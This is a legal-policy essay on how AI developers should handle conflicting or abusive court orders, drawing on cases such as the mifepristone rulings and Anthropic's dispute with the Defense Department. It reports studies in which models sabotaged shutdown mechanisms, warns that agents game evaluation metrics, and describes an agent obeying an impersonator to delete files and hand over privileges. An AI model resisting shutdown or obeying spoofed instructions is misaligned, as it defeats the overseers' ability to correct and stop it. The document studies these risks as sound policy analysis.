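An AI developer may confirm that a court order is genuine and still in force, then receive a different order from another court. If one order requires what the other forbids, the developer has to disobey one of them. Anyone who could arrange this would gain power over the developer. But true contradictions are rare, and a defendant can usually obey both of the rulings that people call conflicting.

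### Disagreement, overlap and contradiction

Courts often disagree about the law without giving anyone incompatible instructions. A federal court in Texas might accept the reading of the anti-hacking statute that the Ninth Circuit rejected in Amazon's case, and order Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of a Texas retailer's store. Perplexity could comply without violating the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which does not require it to enter anyone's store.

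Orders can also overlap. If a Florida court told OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and an Iowa court told it to get parents' consent before collecting minors' data, the company could follow each order in the state where it was issued, or exclude minors in both states.

Two orders contradict each other only if the developer has no way to obey both. Two orders that only forbid things almost never contradict each other, because the developer can obey both by doing nothing. A contradiction therefore almost always involves at least one order that requires action. Such an order can be worded as a prohibition. An order not to retire a model, for example, requires the developer to keep the model running.

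Suppose a Texas court orders the company in the invented trade secret case to switch off its model, while an Ohio court, enforcing a hospital's contract, orders it to keep the hospital's scheduling service running. The company can obey both courts only if it can move the hospital to another model. Technical limits can therefore put otherwise compatible orders in conflict, much as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 completely in response to a partial ban because it couldn't sort users by nationality.

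Orders about data can conflict more directly. A developer can't keep a conversation as evidence for an American court and also erase every copy for a German one, though one of the courts might let a neutral custodian hold the only remaining copy.

### The two mifepristone rulings

Two American courts issued nearly contradictory orders on April 7, 2023. In Amarillo, Judge Kacsmaryk suspended the Food and Drug Administration's 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. Less than an hour later, Judge Thomas Rice in Spokane, Washington, barred the agency from reducing the drug's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia, which had sued to loosen the restrictions on it.

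Kacsmaryk had delayed the effect of his ruling for seven days, so the FDA did not have to choose at once. The Justice Department appealed the Texas ruling and asked Rice what his order required if that ruling took effect. On April 12 the Fifth Circuit left the original approval in place but allowed the suspension of later changes that had made the drug easier to get. Rice answered the next day that his order applied regardless of what the Texas court or the Fifth Circuit had decided. The Supreme Court temporarily blocked the Texas ruling on April 14 and granted a full stay on April 21. In June 2024 it held unanimously that the Texas challengers had no standing to sue.

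The FDA might have been able to obey both judges even without the stay. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting from the stay, doubted that the orders conflicted, because Kacsmaryk had suspended an approval and had not ordered the agency to do anything. The FDA could have declined to act against companies that kept selling the drug. But the manufacturer and pharmacists would then have been selling an unapproved drug and relying on the agency not to enforce the law against them.

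Alito also objected that the government had not appealed Rice's order, and thought it should not benefit from a conflict it had done nothing to remove. His criticism points to a possible abuse, in which a defendant that prefers one of two conflicting orders can choose not to appeal it and then use it as an argument against the other.

### Anthropic's two cases against the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

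Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two statutes. One provides for direct review in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic petitioned that court and, on the same day, sued in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
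| Interim ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Stay refused, April 8 |
| Final ruling | Designation set aside, August 27 | Designation upheld, September 25 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin forbade the agencies to carry out Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban or the § 3252 designation. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) set Anthropic's bond at $100 and delayed the injunction for seven days. The government appealed on the seventh day but did not ask for an emergency stay.

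The D.C. Circuit then refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. Its *Order* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described it as "relatively contained". The judges gave more weight to the danger of a court managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They didn't say which side was likely to win the case.

The department could obey both courts. Lin's injunction let it switch to other suppliers by lawful means and did not require it to use Claude. The D.C. Circuit refused to stop the exclusion but did not order it. Contractors could also comply, because the § 4713 designation barred Claude from their work for the department but not from their work for other customers.

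The final rulings conflicted more sharply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had denied the company due process. The order also set aside the § 3252 designation. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1.

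The orders differ partly because the statutes do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that § 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, whereas § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

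Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the Washington majority concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The statutes do not explain this disagreement about free speech. Lin also relied on Anthropic's lack of access to Claude once the model is running in a national security system, whereas the majority relied on the company's ability to train restrictions into the model beforehand.

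Both courts ruled because neither paused its case for the other. The Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal of the March injunction until the Washington case ended, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. But Lin declined to halt her case, as Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* reported in April, and she reached a final judgment first.

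Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one reason the company gave was a conflict with Lin's ruling. Higher courts are more willing to review a conflict, so litigants often describe a disagreement as one. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

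Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin evidence, and full-court rehearings are rare. No decision had been reported by early December. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin's judgment prevents it from enforcing the wider business ban.

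### A regulator's second halt

A company can also receive conflicting messages from a court and a regulator. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, the deepwater drilling dispute described earlier, Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans blocked the Interior Department's first drilling halt on June 22, 2010, and the department issued a second on July 12.

The oil companies could obey both Feldman's injunction and the regulator by leaving their rigs idle, because the injunction allowed them to drill but did not order them to. They had good reason to stay idle even between the two halts, since the department had immediately announced that it would issue a second one. When the Fifth Circuit refused to stay the injunction in early July, it noted that the department had not shown drilling was likely to resume.

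The Fifth Circuit voted two to one in 2012 to reverse Feldman's contempt finding, because his injunction covered only the first halt. The dissenting judge thought the department had deliberately defeated the injunction.

Lin's injunction against the Defense Department avoids this gap by forbidding the officials to take "any other action" to further the purposes of Hegseth's ban, so they could not reissue the ban under a new name. But this wording is harder to apply. The department remained free to drop Claude by lawful means, and someone may have to decide what its purpose was in doing so.

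If a court lifts a halt on an AI model and the regulator imposes another, the developer can safely keep the model off until a judge has considered the second halt. This favors whoever wants the model stopped. A regulator can use the time to correct a procedural mistake, or to prolong an unlawful halt that it expects the court to overturn.

### Google and the Canadian order

Courts in different countries share no higher court, so their disagreements can last indefinitely. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its former distributor Datalink of selling Equustek's product as its own. Datalink left the province and kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its Canadian search results but left them visible elsewhere. In 2014 a British Columbia judge ordered Google, which was not a party to the original dispute,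 to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017 by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the internet has no borders, and that a removal limited to Canada would do little to stop sales that were mostly abroad. It added that Google could ask the British Columbia court to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law.

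Google sued Equustek in federal court in California, and Equustek did not appear. Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction on November 2, 2017, and made it permanent in December. He found that a federal statute protecting websites from liability for other people's content probably shielded Google.

Google could still obey both orders. Davila had forbidden Equustek to enforce the Canadian order in the United States, but he had not forbidden Google to remove the pages. When Google returned to British Columbia, the judge there refused in April 2018 to change the Canadian order, because American law gave Google a right to display the pages but did not require it to do so.

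The Canadian courts had good reason to act, because Datalink had ignored every narrower order. But the same reasoning would let a court in a country with severe censorship laws dictate what an AI developer's chatbot may say everywhere. The developer could obey without breaking American law, because the First Amendment protects its right to publish an answer but does not require it to. Courts could then each order something removed from a model worldwide without contradicting one another's orders.

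### Anti-suit injunctions in phone-patent cases

An anti-suit injunction forbids a party from starting or continuing a case in another court. It binds the litigant, who faces penalties at home for disobeying, rather than the foreign judge. Courts have long issued these injunctions, but disputes over phone patents turned them into a contest between countries.

Companies that contribute patents to a common standard such as 4G usually promise to license them on fair terms. A phone maker and a patent owner who disagree about the price can sue in any country that has granted the patents. A court in one country may set a worldwide royalty while a court in another is about to ban the phones.

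In an early American example from 2012, a judge in Seattle barred Motorola from enforcing a German injunction against Windows and the Xbox until he had decided whether Motorola had broken its promise to license video patents to Microsoft fairly. The Ninth Circuit upheld his order because the American case could resolve the dispute and the effect on the German court was tolerable. Motorola could obey both courts because the German injunction gave it a right it did not have to use.

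China's Supreme People's Court issued a stronger order on August 28, 2020. A German court had just ruled for the patent owner Conversant against Huawei, after approving a royalty about 18 times the rate set by a Chinese court. Within 48 hours of Huawei's request and without hearing Conversant, the Chinese judges barred Conversant from enforcing the German ruling. They threatened to fine Conversant one million yuan (roughly $145,000) for each day it disobeyed.

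A month later, a court in Wuhan barred the American patent company InterDigital from pursuing legal action against Xiaomi in India, or seeking injunctions or royalty rulings elsewhere. Violations would bring a similar daily fine. The Delhi High Court responded with an anti-anti-suit injunction, which forbids a party from enforcing an anti-suit injunction. It later required Xiaomi to deposit money to cover any Chinese fine on InterDigital. A court in Munich also ordered Xiaomi not to use the Chinese injunction to stop InterDigital's German cases. The companies settled in August 2021.

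On Christmas Day 2020, a Wuhan court hearing a dispute between Ericsson and Samsung told Ericsson to drop or suspend related cases outside China, and not to ask another court to block that order. Three days later in East Texas, Judge Gilstrap issued a temporary restraining order to stop Samsung from enforcing the Wuhan order. In January 2021 he replaced it with a preliminary injunction that required Samsung to reimburse Ericsson for any Chinese fines. If the Wuhan court fined Ericsson $145,000 a day, Samsung would owe Ericsson the same amount, so it would gain nothing by asking for the fine. The companies settled that May.

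Even these orders did not formally contradict each other, because the Wuhan order bound Ericsson and the Texas order bound Samsung. Ericsson could have obeyed the Wuhan order by giving up its Texas case. The pressure came from what it would lose by obeying, as in other hold-up cases. A large company could afford to fight in four countries, but a small AI developer might drop a strong defense in one country to avoid a daily fine in another.

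The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in February 2022 that China had an unwritten policy of using these injunctions to weaken foreign patents. A WTO panel agreed that the policy existed but mostly rejected the claim that it broke the WTO's intellectual property agreement. On July 21, 2025, arbitrators reversed the main part of that decision on appeal. They held that a WTO member may not frustrate the exercise of patent rights in another member's territory, and gave China 90 days to comply. By then all the companies that had received the 2020 injunctions discussed here had settled, so the ruling could only affect later cases.

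### How courts limit conflict

The quickest remedy is a stay. The D.C. Circuit's order in Anthropic's case lists what an American court considers: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect the other side, and where the public interest lies. Judges can also delay their own orders, as Kacsmaryk and Lin did for a week. That gives a higher court time to act before anyone has to choose which order to obey. Lin refused to delay her final judgment because the government had been under her preliminary injunction for five months without showing any harm.

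Under the first-to-file rule, a federal court will usually pause or transfer a case that duplicates an earlier one in another federal court. Judges make exceptions when the first case was a tactical move, as when a company that knows it is about to be sued rushes to file its own case in a friendlier court. The rule works poorly when the cases have different parties or rest on different statutes, as Anthropic's did.

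State and foreign courts more often rely on comity, the practice of respecting another court's proceedings without being bound by them. A judge may pause a case, recognize a foreign ruling or decline to issue an anti-suit injunction. Comity is discretionary, however, and courts stop extending it when each thinks the other has shown it too little respect. The German and Indian courts that blocked the Wuhan injunctions believed they were protecting their own jurisdiction from interference.

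Combining the cases in one court removes the problem. Besides the pretrial consolidation described earlier, Congress has provided a lottery for many challenges to federal agency rules. If people challenge the same rule in several appeals courts within ten days, a judicial panel picks one of those courts at random to hear every case. In November 2021, opponents and supporters of a federal vaccination rule for large employers filed in 12 circuits. The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule, the lottery gave the cases to the Sixth Circuit, and that court lifted the suspension a month later. The Supreme Court blocked the rule again in January 2022. The lottery kept one appeals court in charge at a time, but the rule's status still changed repeatedly.

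The Anti-Injunction Act, which dates from 1793, generally forbids federal courts to halt state court proceedings, so an AI developer usually cannot get a federal judge to block a harmful state court order. The Act makes exceptions where Congress has expressly authorized an injunction or where a federal court needs one to protect its own jurisdiction or judgments. In *Atlantic Coast Line v. Locomotive Engineers* (1970), a Florida court had banned a railroad union's picketing although a federal judge had earlier refused to. The Supreme Court held that the federal judge could not then block the state injunction, even if the Florida court was wrong about federal law. The union had to appeal through the Florida courts and finally to the U.S. Supreme Court.

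One exception covers civil rights suits against state officials, so OpenAI could argue that Florida's request to stop its development violates the Constitution. But under a separate doctrine, federal judges usually decline to interfere when a state has already begun certain enforcement actions in its own courts. OpenAI would then need a stay from a Florida appeals court.

### Five tie-breaking rules

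If these tools fail or take too long, a developer may need its own rule for choosing between contradictory orders. Legislators have not supplied one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop AI systems in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

A developer must obey every order that binds it, whatever its own rules say, so a tie-breaking rule is useful only when it cannot obey them all or when an order comes from a court without power over it. The mifepristone rulings illustrate what each of five simple rules would have done if the FDA had adopted it and both rulings had been in effect.

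The developer could obey whichever order came first. Under this rule, the FDA would have followed the Texas ruling because Kacsmaryk signed it less than an hour before Rice signed his. The rule is easy to apply and discourages a losing party from looking for a second judge. However, it starts a race to file, which an applicant who gets an order without notice to the other side will usually win. Such races happened before 1988, when the first appeals court to receive a challenge to an agency's decision normally heard all the challenges. Lawyers kept telephone lines open to colleagues waiting at the clerk's desk so that the colleagues could file within seconds of the decision. Congress then replaced the first-to-file rule with the lottery.

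The developer could also obtain the first order itself through a friendly suit like the one described earlier. Its own rule would then require it to ignore a regulator's later order to retrain the model.

Obeying the latest order would take account of new evidence and corrections. American law does something similar when two courts reach opposite final judgments in the same dispute, and the later judgment normally controls. That works because the loser could have relied on the first judgment in the second case. Courts seldom treat temporary orders so carefully, and a claimant can always seek a newer one. If the FDA had obeyed the latest order, it would have followed Rice on April 7, the Fifth Circuit on April 12 and Rice again on April 13. A trial judge's new order could even override a higher court's earlier stay. Each side would keep returning to court, and an AI service might switch on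 and off with every ruling.

A cautious developer might follow the strictest order, since wrongly restricting a potentially dangerous system may do less harm than wrongly running it. But under this rule, any one court can freeze the system, even if the developer wins in every other court. Claimants who file 20 independent requests, each with a 5 percent chance of success, have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one restrictive order. The rule also works only if orders can be ranked by strictness. If one court orders a developer to install a new safety filter and another forbids it because the filter discriminates against some users, neither order is obviously stricter.

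Another approach is to follow the court in the developer's home jurisdiction. The developer knows that court's procedures and can appeal its orders, and a claimant could not break a tie against a San Francisco company by getting another order in Amarillo. But every claimant would then go to the home court. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a few courts there would gain power over much of the world's AI. A weak order from California would also override a sound one from elsewhere, such as an order protecting a Canadian business from fraud.

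The home court rule also gives the developer some control over which court decides, because it can move its headquarters or reincorporate. If the developer's home country lacks independent courts, the government would control the deciding court and, through it, the AI system. The rule would not have resolved the conflicting orders to the FDA, because the agency has its headquarters in Maryland and neither order came from a court there.

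Finally, the developer could halt the disputed activity until the courts resolve the contradiction. A halt often decides the case in one side's favor, even though it looks neutral. For mifepristone, it would have meant taking the drug off the market, which was what the Texas challengers wanted. A policy of halting also gives people a reason to create conflicts between courts. If one court had already ordered a feature removed, a competitor could arrange for a friendly customer to obtain an order from another court that the developer keep it. Under its own policy, the developer would then shut down the feature, or the whole service if it could not isolate the feature, and the competitor could get the service stopped without obtaining an order to stop it.

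The damage depends on how long the contradiction lasts. The Supreme Court took 14 days to grant the full stay in the mifepristone case. At $20 million a day, the figure used earlier for a large developer, a halt that long would cost $280 million. In the Google case, 165 days passed between the first California injunction and the British Columbia court's refusal to change its order. A halt that long would cost $3.3 billion, and both orders would still be in force at the end of it.

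## Deference rules that resist abuse

Contradictory orders are rare. Much more often, a developer will face a single order that may be abusive and must decide how quickly and fully its system should comply. It could choose among four rules: the system obeys any authentic order at once, acts only on instructions that come through its developer, judges each order's merits itself, or adjusts its response to the type of order and the stage of the case.

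None of these rules can excuse contempt. Under *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, a developer has to obey a binding order or ask a court to lift it. But the developer can choose what its system does in the first minutes after an order arrives, how the system carries out the order, and whether to act on orders that do not bind the developer, such as a libel judgment against a blogger.

### Obeying every authentic order at once

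Suppose the AI company in the trade secret example programs its system to obey any authentic order immediately. The system receives the competitor's overnight order, confirms that a court issued it and shuts down within seconds, and the company's lawyers don't find out until morning.

To exploit this rule, the competitor needs one genuine order from one judge. It can apply without notice, file in a friendly courthouse or arrange a collusive suit, and the tactic works even if the court lifts the order at the later hearing. Only the judge has any discretion, but the competitor chooses the court and supplies the evidence.

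Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that if AI systems enforce every law perfectly, people who want to challenge a law could face penalties before a court hears their case. Likewise, if an AI system obeyed court orders instantly, an abusive order would do its damage before the developer could appeal.

The rule also depends heavily on the authenticity check. Perez describes an incident, documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges to him. An owner can usually restart an agent, but restarting it does not restore deleted files or remove an intruder.

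### Acting only through the developer

Under the second approach, which is close to current practice, the system ignores any court order it comes across. The court serves the order on the developer, whose lawyers confirm that it is genuine, work out what it requires and decide whether to seek a stay. Engineers then change the system through the same controls they use for any other update.

If a system accepts court orders only through its developer, a forger has to deceive the developer's legal department instead of a program. A claimant with a genuine but abusive order can still get the service stopped, because the developer risks contempt if it refuses, but the developer has at least a few hours to ask a court for relief. The developer itself can exploit this rule most easily, because it can pass its own system an order from a friendly suit, in which both sides want the same ruling.

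The developer gains most of the discretion. It can read an order narrowly, as Apple did with the injunction about payment links, or delay complying with an order it dislikes. Courts can punish this only after someone notices.

The rule also assumes that the developer can stop the system. Perez points out that an agent usually depends on several firms. The model's provider can stop it from answering, but another company's server may keep carrying out instructions the model has already issued. If a customer runs its own copy of the model, the developer may have no control over it.

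### Letting the system judge the merits

An AI system that judged orders on their merits would read the complaint, the evidence and the law, and obey only if it thought the order was justified. This is the only rule of the four that could catch a sham in which every document is genuine. For example, a system that knew the competitor's secrets were already public could see that the claim was worthless.

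The rule gives both sides a reason to manipulate the system. A claimant might fabricate evidence to make a bad order look sound, while a defendant might persuade its own agent that a sound order is a sham. Kolt notes that developers are likely to build many AI agents on a few underlying models, which would make the agents' legal errors highly correlated. An argument that fools one agent may therefore fool thousands, whereas a claimant who persuades one judge still has to persuade the next.

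Letting an AI system rule on court orders gives discretion to the system and whoever trained it. Kolt argues that an AI agent that helps enforce rules it is subject to would have an incentive to be lenient, for example by relaxing cryptocurrency regulations that hinder its own transactions. A system that rules on an order to switch itself off has the same conflict of interest.

Some experiments suggest that this conflict could matter. Perez cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. They did so even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and the models may have suspected they were being tested. In a more realistic benchmark that Perez also cites, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehavior, at about 16 percent. Neither result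 shows how often a deployed system would resist a court order, but both are reasons not to let a system decide whether it should be shut down.

Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI systems could not yet make the complex normative judgments that some forms of legal reasoning require, although they expected improvement. Better reasoning would help with difficult cases, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. Unlike a judge, the system also could not summon witnesses or order either side to produce documents. Perez concludes that an agent should not be able to decide whether a valid stop command binds it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command.

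### Grading the response

A graded rule gives the system a few responses that it can carry out immediately and leaves everything else to the developer. The response depends on what the order requires and whether the judge has heard both sides. One version might look like this:

| What the order requires | Judge has heard one side | Judge has heard both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one account or feature | Pause it at once and notify the developer | Pause it at once |
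| Stop a whole service | Accept no new work while the developer plans a wind-down | Wind down on the court's timetable |
| Change what the system tells users | Wait for the developer's instructions | Make the change once the developer confirms its scope |
| Delete, disclose or transfer something | Lock and preserve it while the developer asks for a hearing | Comply by the deadline, after the developer has had a chance to seek a stay |

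A developer bound by an order must complete all these steps by the court's deadline. If the judge refuses to extend it, the developer has to comply in full.

The table treats stopping differently from acting because a pause is usually easier to reverse. A false order to pause an account may delay its owner a few days, but a false order to transfer money or disclose conversations can do permanent harm. An attacker who can command actions can also use the system for purposes unrelated to the lawsuit.

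An order to act can be worded as a prohibition, so the developer should classify each order by what the system would have to do and send unclear cases to a lawyer. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes requires a human agent to ask for clarification, and suggest adapting such rules for AI systems.

A one-sided order gets a weaker automatic response because the judge has seen only the claimant's evidence. The response should also expire when the order does. If a 14-day restraining order lapses and the developer forgets to lift the pause, the claimant gets a longer pause than the judge approved.

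The developer should try complying with an order narrowly before complying widely. When the US auto safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in 2023 over their automatic steering feature, Tesla sent a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions. According to Perez, every car stayed on the road. An AI developer may similarly be able to filter some answers or suspend one tool. It should tell the court what it has done, because a judge who discovers an undisclosed narrow reading may treat it as evasion.

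If the whole service has to stop, some users will need time. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". A hospital that uses an AI scheduling service needs a similar allowance. The developer could stop accepting new appointments, give the hospital a copy of the existing ones and then turn the service off. Preparing this in advance would shorten the delay the developer has to request.

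The system must also notify the developer immediately, with a copy of the order and a record of what it has done, so that the developer can appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, is a partial model for fast review. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The large developer in the earlier example, which loses $20 million a day, would lose $100 million over a five-day wait.

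Perez criticizes the bill because it sets no time limit on the shutdown and no conditions for resuming service. He proposes that an emergency stop order give reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless renewed, and specify who can certify that the system may restart. He has government agencies in mind, but a developer could ask a judge to put the same terms in an injunction.

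In the trade secret example, the graded rule would prevent much of the damage. On the night of the order, the system stops accepting new work and alerts the company. The engineers cannot remove the disputed material from the model, so they add a filter that blocks answers containing it. In the morning, the company's lawyers ask the judge to accept the filter until the hearing. If she refuses, the hospitals get an orderly shutdown. The competitor may still cause a short interruption, but it can no longer count on taking every customer overnight.

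The competitor would adapt, perhaps by asking the court to pause only the feature that earns the most money, since the system would obey a narrow order immediately. It could also split a broad request into twenty narrow ones. The developer can counter this by limiting how much the system may pause automatically each week, but someone has to choose the limit. The graded rule therefore leaves some discretion to the people who define its categories and some to those who apply them at night.

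### When stopping is dangerous

A simpler rule would have the system stop whenever it is unsure about an order. Early railways worked this way. Small explosive charges on the track warned drivers of danger ahead, and under an 1898 British rule book that Perez examined, a driver who ran over one and then saw no other signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal too. An unnecessary stop delayed the train by a few minutes, while failing to stop could kill people.

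But a stopped train is a hazard to the train behind it. The same rules required the guard of a stranded train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying charges to warn the next driver. Stopping was a safe default because the railway also protected the stopped train.

The 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows what can happen without such protection. Firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following the railway's instructions, left its locomotive switched off. The locomotive had been keeping the air brakes pressurized. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down a chemical plant abruptly can also be dangerous, because it can release heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control.

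A stop can also do economic harm. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico after the 2010 halt on deepwater drilling, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate by Amanda Hale that about 60,000 jobs disappeared along the coast. The halt followed a catastrophic blowout, so it may have been justified despite this harm.

Stopping is almost always safe for a chatbot that drafts marketing copy, but it is riskier for an agent halfway through a task. If an agent has canceled a patient's old appointment but has not booked the new one, an immediate stop leaves the patient with neither. Stopping an agent that defends a network against intruders may leave the network exposed.

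Stopping an AI system when a court orders it is a reasonable presumption, but it needs exceptions, and developers have an incentive to claim too many. A company that dislikes an order can almost always find a customer who would suffer from it. One safeguard is to make developers list the shutdowns that would be dangerous and prepare for them before any dispute begins. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a developer had already listed a hospital, the hospital would get a wind-down. If the developer first mentioned the hospital after losing in court, it would have to explain why it hadn't done so earlier.

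### What a filter costs

Any rule that delays or refuses some orders will hold up some sound ones and let some abusive ones through. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer receives 100 orders, of which 90 are sound and 10 are abusive. Obeying an abusive order causes 20 units of harm, and ignoring a sound one causes 5. A filter blocks 80 percent of the abusive orders but also 10 percent of the sound ones.

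If the developer obeys every order, the 10 abusive ones do 200 units of harm. With the filter, it obeys 2 abusive orders, which do 40 units of harm, and ignores 9 sound ones, which does another 45. The total is 85, so the filter is better. But if the sound orders concern dangerous systems, so that ignoring each one does 50 units of harm, the 9 mistakes do 450 and the total rises to 490. Obeying every order is then better.

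| Policy | Abusive orders obeyed | Sound orders ignored | Total if ignoring a sound order costs 5 | Total if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey all | 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Use the filter | 2 | 9 | 85 | 490 |
| Ignore all | 0 | 90 | 450 | 4,500 |

The filter prevents 8 × 20 = 160 units of harm from abusive orders, and it wrongly blocks 9 sound orders. It is worth using if ignoring a sound order causes less than 160 / 9, or about 18, units of harm.

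The share of abusive orders matters just as much. If the harm from ignoring a sound order is 5, the filter is worthwhile once about 3 percent of orders are abusive. If the harm is 50, that threshold rises to about 24 percent. In Volokh's study of libel orders sent to Google, between a fifth and a quarter were suspicious, so a filter made sense for orders that Google was free to ignore. No comparable count exists for injunctions against AI developers, and none of the injunctions described earlier has been shown to be abusive. A developer that assumed the same share would probably block too many sound orders.

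Delaying a suspicious order can do much less harm than ignoring it. Suppose the filter holds an order for a day while someone checks it, and that delaying a sound order for a day does 10 units of harm, while ignoring it would do 50. If the check correctly identifies every order that the filter holds, the total harm is 9 × 10 for the delayed sound orders plus 2 × 20 for the abusive ones that slip through, or 130, which is less than the harm from obeying every order. This is why the graded rule pauses or preserves things while the developer seeks a hearing. The rule works poorly if a day's delay could be catastrophic.

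Attackers will also learn how the filter works. If they adapt until it catches only 20 percent of abusive orders, the total in the original example becomes 8 × 20 + 9 × 5 = 205, slightly worse than with no filter. A developer therefore has to keep measuring how well its filter works, which is hard because the developer may never learn which of the orders it obeyed were abusive.

### Who decides that an order is a sham

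The calculation adds up everyone's losses, but the developer does not bear them all. The developer suffers much of the harm from an abusive order, while most of the harm from ignoring a sound one falls on other people. If the developer considered only its own losses and faced no penalty, it would ignore all 100 orders, which would reduce its own losses by 200 and increase other people's by 450.

The main objection to every filter is that it would give developers a respectable technical reason to refuse orders they dislike, and companies rarely think the orders against them are fair. A court order is valuable because it binds people who disagree with it. The woman who got her alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked had no power over OpenAI except through the court. If the company could have called her case a sham and waited, the order would have been little more than a request. If the AI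 system itself applied the filter, people could lose control of the system in exactly the cases where they needed to correct it.

Regulation already has a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act requires a business to suspend its use of a high-risk AI system if it has reason to consider the system a risk. Perez objects that the business must judge this largely from instructions written by the system's provider. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only two, from South Korea and Vietnam, in which the trigger for a stop does not depend on the regulated company's own assessment of the danger.

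One reply is that many useful checks require little judgment. A clerk or a simple program can answer the following questions:

- Does the order appear in the court's records under the right case number?
- Has a higher court stayed it?
- Has it expired?
- Does it name this developer?
- Did the other side have a chance to be heard?

Anyone with access to the same records can repeat these checks, so a developer that lies about the answers risks exposure. Developers could also publish their rules in advance and log every order they delay. Kolt and colleagues point out that legal institutions make officials give reasons partly so that others can oversee their decisions. Similarly, a developer could immediately send its reasons for a delay to the issuing court, which could then confirm the order. Perez would keep authentication separate from the agent being stopped, so that the agent could not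 influence the result.

Mechanical checks seldom catch collusive suits or invented defendants, and they wrongly reject some genuine orders that are sealed. The graded rule also relies on words such as "narrow" and "safe," which a clerk cannot apply without judgment.

Choosing the checks also involves discretion. A developer could announce that it obeys only digitally signed orders. This rule would sound neutral and take no judgment to apply, but it would exclude every court that does not sign its orders digitally. A legislature or the courts would be better placed to write the list of checks, since neither profits from keeping a particular AI service running. Until they do, a developer should respond to a failed check with a short delay and a call to the court, and should never discard the order because of it.

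Developers could also try to train AI systems to respect the law for its own sake, so that they would not look for excuses to disobey. Kolt thinks this could make a system follow a rule's purpose as well as its wording. But he considers it an open question whether anyone can build such a system, partly because AI agents tend to exploit the metrics developers use to evaluate them. A system that had learned to appear law-abiding might pass every test and still evade an order later.

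### Screening users or punishing misuse

The law could let anyone stop an AI system but punish those who do so without good reason, instead of filtering orders. Passenger alarms on trains and emergency stops on escalators have long worked this way. In 1933 the alarm handle on a British train carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and using a railway emergency system without reasonable cause is still an offense.

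Penalties do not prevent all misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The culprit can also be hard to find when anyone could have pressed the button. But these stops are short, and the railway can tolerate some false alarms so that a passenger in real danger can get help.

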